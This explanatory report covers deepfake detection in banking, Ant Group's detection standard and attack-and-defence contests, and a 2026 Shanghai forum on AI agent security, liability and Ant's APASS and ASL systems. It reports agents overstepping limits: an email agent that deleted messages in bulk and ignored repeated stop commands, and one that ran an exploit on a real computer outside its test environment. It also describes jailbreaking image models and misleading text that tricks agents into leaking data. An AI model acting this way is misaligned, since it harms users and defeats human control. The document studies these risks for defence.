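Fakes are sometimes much more common than 1 in 1,000. In a Geneva talk reported by Huanqiu, Peng Jin of Ant said that fakes had peaked at 10% of face checks at Southeast Asian banks in 2024, and that Ant's technology had since cut this to 4% at the banks it served. At 4%, about 80% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct, so the same product can be much more useful at a bank where fakes are common than at one where they are rare.

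Peng's other figures are harder to accept. He said the share of identity checks the banks blocked had fallen from 50% to 3%, with accuracy at 99.9%. But if 4% of faces are fake and the banks block only 3% of checks, at least 1% of the decisions must be wrong, so accuracy is at most 99%. If the 3% refers to genuine customers, accuracy is lower still. The figures presumably come from different sets of checks.

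A bank can also respond to an alarm by asking for more evidence instead of refusing the customer. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 90 fakes and 10 genuine customers in the example would fail both. Two similar detectors would share many mistakes, so combining different kinds of check is better. HKMA's *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025), advice from Hong Kong's banking regulator, recommends making sure that the app takes its picture directly from the phone's camera and asking customers to perform varied, randomly chosen actions.

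### A face-swap detection standard for finance

On 6 September 2024, during the conference, the Zhongguancun fintech alliance (ZFIDA) released what Huanqiu described as China's first standard for detecting AI face-swaps in finance. Like the alliance's later framework for large models, it is a voluntary group standard that Ant proposed. ZFIDA's *Technical specification for financial applications of deepfake detection* (2024) lists 17 drafting organisations, including four large banks (ICBC, China Construction Bank, Postal Savings Bank and CITIC), a national fintech certification centre and several companies connected to Ant.

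A detection service must handle still images, silent video and video with speech. The silent videos must show the actions that a liveness check requires. The test data must include at least 5,000 real faces and 5,000 examples of each main type of fake, with a range of ages and lighting. Dark, medium and light skin must each account for at least 30% of the faces. A fifth of the fakes should be ones that most existing detectors rate as low risk, to make the test difficult.

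These are good requirements for a dataset, but the performance rules are weaker. They require accuracy and speed but make robustness to blur and other interference optional. The ability to recognise new kinds of fake is also optional, although the contest had just shown that this was a serious weakness.

To measure the catch rate, a tester first sets the threshold so that a chosen share of real faces passes. The recommended share is 90%, so one genuine customer in ten fails. In the earlier example, that would be 9,990 people, and only 1% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every fake. A tester may choose a stricter level, so a buyer should ask which one the tester used.

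The standard has five grades, and services at the higher grades must reach an "industry-leading" level. The drafters attach no number to that phrase, so a top grade mainly shows how a product compares with its rivals. Huanqiu also reported that Ant's Tianji Lab had checked every clause by experiment and was already testing financial institutions' detectors. The contest, it said, had used the standard's framework. Ant proposed the test, offers to run it and sells a detector that could be graded by it. The banks' involvement adds a little credibility, but results from an independent laboratory would be more convincing. An international standard may eventually make results easier to compare, and BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26655 Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting* describes a proposal with that purpose.

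### The attack-and-defence contests

The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024, a separate event, began on the last day of that year's conference and ended in Wuzhen in November. Ant hosted it with the China Society of Image and Graphics and the regional branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024) describes two tracks. In the first, entrants attacked text-to-image models, for instance by hiding a forbidden request inside an innocent scene, so that developers could find and fix weaknesses. In the second, they used a dataset with over a million fake samples to build detectors for forgeries of the documents customers submit to prove their identity. PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Announces Winners Across Two Competition Tracks* (2024) reports that the contest attracted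 more than 3,200 participants from 18 countries and regions, and that the winners included teams from ByteDance and INTSIG, a maker of document-scanning software.

In 2025 the Defense Challenge became part of the conference's programme. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai competition drives innovation in AI hardware, fintech, cybersecurity* (2025) lists AI security as one of the three subjects of that year's competition. Business Wire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025) reports a prize pool of more than $120,000 and tracks covering identity checks by image, video and speech.

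Each track had one contest for making fakes and another for detecting them. The organisers described this as a closed loop of attack and defence that replaced the older static format. The new format addresses a gap in the 2024 deepfake challenge. The hidden fakes in that challenge were unfamiliar to the detectors but weren't designed to beat those particular detectors, whereas a criminal can keep adjusting a fake until it gets through.

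It is hard to judge how much the new format achieved, because the organisers don't appear to have published a technical account like the one for 2024. Ant had scheduled the results and an awards ceremony for early September 2025. The most informative result would be how often each detector caught rival teams' best fakes at a low false-alarm rate. It is also unclear whether a defence contest followed in 2026. PR Newswire's *Advanced FinTech AI Competition 2026 Kicks Off to Accelerate AI in Finance* (2026) announced that the financial-AI contest was continuing, with prizes of over 1 million yuan.

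### Realistic tests and actual harms

The organisers' main argument for their contests was that they were realistic. Joey Zhou Tianyi, of a Singaporean government research centre that helped organise the 2024 challenge, praised its "highly simulated industrial environment". ZOLOZ's technical director, Yao Weibin, told Wenhui Daily that forgery techniques keep changing and defences have to keep improving. The variety of fakes in MultiFF supports the organisers' argument, and the drop in ordinary networks' scores on the public test shows that the variety made a difference.

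In other respects the test was quite artificial. The organisers cropped and aligned every face, and took many of the real ones from academic collections. A bank's system has to work with poor cameras and bad light, but it also has information that the contestants lacked, such as whether someone has tampered with the phone or tried several faces on one account.

Rankings from later contests also call for caution. In a 2025 competition on forged identity documents, a team from Sun Yat-sen University led clearly on the main test set, but Korshunov (2025) reports that a different team came first on a private dataset. Ant's own security team won a 2026 challenge on detecting AI-generated images, with an AUC of 0.9723 on samples meant to test robustness, according to BestHub's *Ant AI Wins CVPR 2026 Challenge*. This is a strong result against more than 500 teams, but an AUC alone doesn't show how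 many fakes the system catches when it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 real images.

A different criticism is that researchers have been preparing for the wrong fakes. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 389 papers on detection methods and found that 71% dealt with face-swaps and talking-head videos of public figures. Only one focused on sexual images that people make of classmates or acquaintances, and none on live calls. Yet the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 3,443 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Raza also points to voice-clone scams, and to the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake. The percentages are approximate because Raza sorted the papers by keyword and under-sampled security research, but the imbalance is too large for these limitations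 to explain.

Ant's contests fit this criticism only in part. Many of the real faces they used came from celebrity collections, but the contests aimed to protect identity checks from a kind of fraud that Raza's categories don't cover well. The Southeast Asian figures suggest that this fraud is common, although they come from a company that sells defences against it. The contests offer much less help to someone shown in fake intimate images, or to a customer tricked by a cloned voice into sending money from their own account.

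The 2025 speech track came closest to the problem of cloned voices, but a service that verifies a speaker has an easier job than a parent who answers a call from someone who sounds like their daughter. Some researchers would rather attach digital signatures to genuine recordings than keep trying to detect fakes, but Raza replies that an ordinary phone call carries no signature to check. He wants detectors that work during the call, on compressed telephone sound, and contests that score how quickly they give a warning. Such a contest would be hard to build because telephone companies and the police hold most recordings of real scam calls.

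## What rules and safeguards did speakers propose for AI agents?

On the afternoon of 9 September 2026, the day before the conference formally opened, nearly 20 specialists met for an insight forum on the security of AI agents and who should be responsible for their actions. Shanghai's information security trade association, Ant and a local research institute ran it for the organising committee. The speakers came from internet regulators, standards bodies, universities and companies. The fullest account is Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何管行为、管关系？外滩大会纵论智能体安全坐标与责任边界* (2026), though it is a sympathetic source because the newspaper's data institute was a media supporter of the forum.

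The forum's main claim was that oversight has to move from what models generate to what agents do. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly follow the older approach. An expert from a Chinese internet regulator compared four other approaches: Singapore has written a special framework for agents, the European Union applies its existing laws, the United States starts from technical standards, and Britain divides the work among several regulators. The expert thought all four were converging on the same risks of agents misusing their permissions, exceeding their authority or leaking data.

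Another speaker wanted oversight to also cover relationships between agents. For example, a travel assistant might give a customer's passport number to a hotel's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent. Each company may have permission for its own step, even though the customer never agreed to the insurer having the number. Richard Sutton had told the 2025 conference that agents could cooperate without central control, but these speakers wanted shared rules for how they did so. Zhu Chuanqun, who heads agent security at Ant, said companies still struggle to stop problems spreading down a chain of agents and to recognise the identities of agents from other companies' systems.

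Some of this work had appeared at other events in 2025. At Shanghai's World AI Conference that July, the research institute CAICT released a technical report on the safety of agents on phones and other devices, according to City News Service (2025). Huanqiu reported that Ant then showed ASL at China's national cybersecurity week. ASL is a method for connecting agents securely, and it became an important part of Ant's 2026 plans.

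### Fast attacks and slow errors

Zhou Zhifeng, a senior vice-president of Ant, opened the forum with the example of a company that has 30,000 staff and 100,000 active agents, about three per person. Southern Metropolis Daily doesn't name the company or define "active". Agents also differ in risk, and one that summarises meetings is much less dangerous than one that can change the payroll. Still, the example shows why people can't approve everything by hand. If each agent asked for one approval a day and each approval took a minute, the company would need more than 200 full-time staff to handle the requests.

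Ren Kui, a vice-president of Hangzhou Dianzi University who also helps run a state laboratory on data security, was more concerned about attackers. He said that AI can now go from finding a flaw to completing an attack in as little as 27 seconds, while serious flaws take a long time to repair on average. Comparing the fastest attack with the average repair exaggerates the gap, but a defence that relies on someone reading an alarm would be too slow even if attacks took much longer. Ren expected defenders to face huge numbers of attacking agents that keep improving.

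Wei Tao, Ant's chief technology security officer, said an agent receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads in one context without clear boundaries between them, so misleading text can trick it into revealing private information. Ordinary language is also vague, so an agent told to "book somewhere cheap" has to guess the maximum price. Written prohibitions are a weak safeguard on their own, and Wei cited research in which about 80% of them could be circumvented.

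Two cases reported that autumn support him. Science and Technology Daily's *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (2026) describes an executive who had told an email agent to ask before deleting anything. During a long task, the system compressed its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. The executive told it several times to stop and finally had to shut down the computer. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports a case from Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua, whose student asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw in an isolated test environment. The agent instead tried the flaw on the student's work computer and wiped all the data.

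Wei compared such failures to acute illness, because people notice them. He worried more about chronic illness, and said that even a 2% rate of wrong decisions could build up over time into damage that nobody can repair. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and errors are independent, then

P(no errors in n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Steps in the task | No errors, at 2% per step | No errors, if a check catches nine in ten errors |
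|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

This illustration treats errors as independent, an assumption Wei did not make. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent that misreads a date will get every later booking wrong too. At the same average error rate, clustering makes a perfect run more likely than the table shows, but makes bad runs worse. Some errors are also harmless or easy to reverse.

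Wei proposed controlling unpredictable intelligence with a predictable structure, and the last column shows the appeal of this approach. The email agent's rule existed only as text that the model could lose. If the mail system had required a person to click a button before anything was deleted, the messages would have survived even when the model lost the rule. The 2025 standard for financial models relies on fixed procedures for the same reason.

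### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Chen Liang, dean of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued that an agent can't bear legal liability because, although it can make decisions on its own, it doesn't understand their consequences and can't control its own behaviour. Chen said liability should instead fall on those who control the agent, based on who set the system's goals and risk limits, trained the model and reviewed its output. Chen would also consider who could have prevented the harm and who gained from the agent's actions. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, likewise said in October that responsibility must ultimately rest with the people, organisations or platforms behind an agent.

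The position seems sensible, since fining software would compensate nobody and might let its owner avoid responsibility. Dividing responsibility among several owners is harder. Suppose a user asks a personal agent for a refundable hotel room at no more than 500 yuan a night. The agent deals with the hotel's agent and pays for two nights. The user's plans change, the room turns out to be non-refundable, and the user loses 1,000 yuan. At a conference panel the next day, Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, listed four possible causes of a failed purchase, according to 快科技's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：做智能体商业爆发的“催化剂”* (2026). Chen's tests give a fairly clear answer about who is responsible in each case.

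| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The user forgot to ask for a refundable room | User | User, or an agent that asked |
| The personal agent ignored the condition | Its provider | Its provider |
| The condition got lost between the two agents | Operator of the connection | The operator, or either agent by confirming the terms |
| The hotel's agent described the room wrongly | Hotel, or its software supplier | The same |

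Asking who benefited is less useful for finding who was at fault, because everyone hoped to gain. The user wanted a room, the hotel wanted a sale, and the agent's provider and the payment company may both have earned a fee. Knowing who benefited could help decide who should insure against losses when nobody was careless.

The tests can also conflict. The payment company may control neither agent, yet it could have compared the booking with the user's request and stopped the payment. It would owe nothing if liability depended only on control, but it might owe a share if the ability to prevent harm also counted. That share would grow as its checks improved, so a company might prefer to check less carefully unless the law also set a minimum level of checking.

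The user probably has to pay first, because under China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system. Recovering the money depends on proving which of the four things happened. Fu Shan of CAICT raised a related problem in the email case: if an agent acts through its user's account and has no identity of its own, it is hard to separate the agent's actions from the user's.

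### The new standards

Work on two voluntary group standards also began at the forum. The Cyber Security Association of China had approved both as projects, and Ant is drafting them with research institutes, telephone operators and other internet companies.

The standard on identity and authorisation covers who an agent is, whom it represents and what it may do. It links the identities of the agent, the user and the environment in which the agent runs. Permissions depend on the task. For example, a hotel-booking agent might get access to payment only when it is ready to pay and lose it once the booking is complete, so a stolen permission would be useful for minutes instead of months.

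The companion standard covers security while an agent is running, from the user's original request through the agent's plan and use of tools to the final result. It requires the operator to detect and deal with departures from the request, including when an agent has proper authorisation but uses it for something else.

The government is also working on national standards. In July 2026 it issued a practical guide for companies that deploy agents. An expert told the forum that drafters were speeding up work on a mandatory standard for basic security requirements. Further standards will cover data handling, AI guardrails and ways to grade an organisation's security. A national series on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, already covers identity codes, credentials and authentication. The mandatory standard matters most for protecting users, because a careless company can ignore a voluntary one.

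The forum's closing panel wanted controls to vary with the risk. The panellists insisted that a person must always be able to intervene in essential services. They named permissions, monitoring and an automatic cut-off as the main tools. A speaker at the October computing congress proposed four broader limits: an agent may not change its final goal, approve its own upgrades, acquire more resources or widen its own permissions. Ordinary access controls can enforce the last two fairly well. The limit on goals is much harder to enforce because an agent's settings don't show its goal.

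### How Ant's system works

Ant's main speaker on the technology is Chen Liang, chief technology officer for Alipay and Ant's security business, whose name is written with the same characters as the law dean's. In 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026), he said that AI payment changes the old problem because the user may be absent when the agent pays, and the authorisation is broader than for a traditional automatic payment. A monthly phone bill goes to one known company, whereas a shopping agent may pay a shop its user has never heard of.

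Ant's answer is "know your agent", or KYA, a name modelled on the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. On 11 September it launched a service called APASS to perform these checks. ITBear科技资讯's *AI新经济走向真实商业，蚂蚁APASS构建Agent信任基础设施* (2026), a favourable write-up of the launch, lists its functions as registration, continuous verification, protection of the user's intent and preservation of evidence. Days later Ant demonstrated the process at the 2026 cybersecurity week, as described in IT新闻网's *AI上岗先验身份，办事不能越界* (2026), another promotional piece. For the hotel booking, it would work roughly like this:

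1. The hotel's agent applies to join the network, and a recognised authority issues it a unique identity. APASS distinguishes the agent's fixed identity, its identity while running and the identity of the person or company responsible for it.
2. The user authorises the personal agent. The credential stays on the user's phone, covers only the current task, and can be withdrawn at any time.
3. The two agents connect through ASL, short for Agent Security Link. They verify each other's identity, open an encrypted channel and pass on the user's request with protection against alteration. ASL also limits what each agent may do at each step.
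4. APASS checks identity and authorisation before the transaction. During it, the service looks for unusual behaviour or a departure from what the user wanted.
5. In the demonstration, the user had to approve any spending. Afterwards APASS keeps records in case of a dispute.

The approval in step 5 is a strong safeguard, but it prevents the agent from paying while the user is away. If Ant drops it for small or routine purchases, safety will depend more on the automatic checks.

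ASL is meant to work alongside two existing protocols: MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which lets agents exchange tasks. CAICT released it with more than 20 companies and IIFAA, an industry authentication alliance. CAICT said existing links made identities hard to verify and messages easy to tamper with. AntTech's *How Ant Group’s ASL Protocol Bridges the Trust Gap in Multi‑Agent Collaboration* names Ant as a leader of the alliance and lists parking payments and shared transport as uses for ASL. Slides presented at W3C (2026), the web standards body, show Alipay's service agents communicating through A2A with ASL as the security layer.

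Encryption and signatures can prove who sent a request and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the agent understood it. If the personal agent turns "refundable" into "flexible check-in", ASL will still deliver the request with that mistake in it. Detecting the mistake requires judging meaning, and a system that does this will miss some errors and block some valid purchases, much as deepfake detectors miss some fake faces and reject some real ones.

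A separate design, *InterSAGE* (2026), would stop permissions from growing as a task moves along a long chain of agents. Each agent carries a signed identity card that states what it may do. When it hands part of a task to another agent, it can issue only a card with narrower powers, and cancelling the original cancels every card below it. Spending limits also need a running total, because an agent with 2,000 yuan could give three helpers limits of 1,500 yuan each, and together they could overspend without any of them breaking its own limit.

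Han Xinyi also wanted a check on whether a merchant's agent does its job well. An agent verified as belonging to a hotel, for example, might still get the hotel's refund policy wrong. APASS's four advertised functions don't include such a check.

### Adoption and independent evidence

Ant announced that APASS had connected more than 1 million agents from 442 providers. 财经网's *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (2026) repeated both figures on launch day. Fuller reports said that only 110,000 of the agents, about 11%, had been activated. The connected agents average more than 2,200 per provider, so a few large platforms may have registered them in bulk. Ant's Chen said the same week that commerce through agents was still at an early stage, which fits the lower figure better.

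Ant also said that over 50 institutions had joined a plan to build the system and its standards. Of the 15 named in the launch report, five are Ant, Alibaba or businesses they own. Xiaomi, OPPO and Lenovo are more meaningful members, because agents often run on their devices. Ant says it is also linking its checks with Visa's and Mastercard's schemes.

None of these figures measures safety. As with Ant's platform for testing models, the announcements omit the error rates, in this case the shares of unauthorised purchases that APASS let through and of valid ones it blocked. They also give no results from attacks by outside experts. CAICT's participation shows that a government institute takes the approach seriously, but CAICT helped release ASL, so it isn't an independent judge. Its vice-president, Ao Li, said in November that connections between agents from different companies and platforms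 were still in technical validation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

Ant's role in drafting the standards helps because a payments company sees frauds and failures that a committee of academics might not think of. But the drafts also resemble Ant's own product, APASS. The identity standard links agent, user and running environment, while APASS links fixed identity, running identity and responsible party. The runtime standard and APASS both look for departures from the user's intent. Ant's engineers and the other drafters may simply have reached the same sensible design, but the resemblance still gives Ant a head start in meeting the standards, and rivals with different designs may have to rebuild their products.

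A certificate would therefore show a buyer that APASS has certain features, but not that they stop theft. Ant also controls the records, and in the hotel dispute it could be one of the companies that owe the user money, so users and courts would need access to a copy that Ant can't alter.

Ant may not control the whole system. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November, organisers launched a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities across different systems, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). Ant, Huawei, Tencent and 17 other organisations also issued a voluntary convention that calls for risk assessments, automatic cut-offs and sharing information about threats. A shared registry would make it easier for merchants to accept agents that don't use APASS. The mandatory national standard could go further by requiring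 attack tests by a laboratory that neither sells agent security nor belongs to Ant's alliance.
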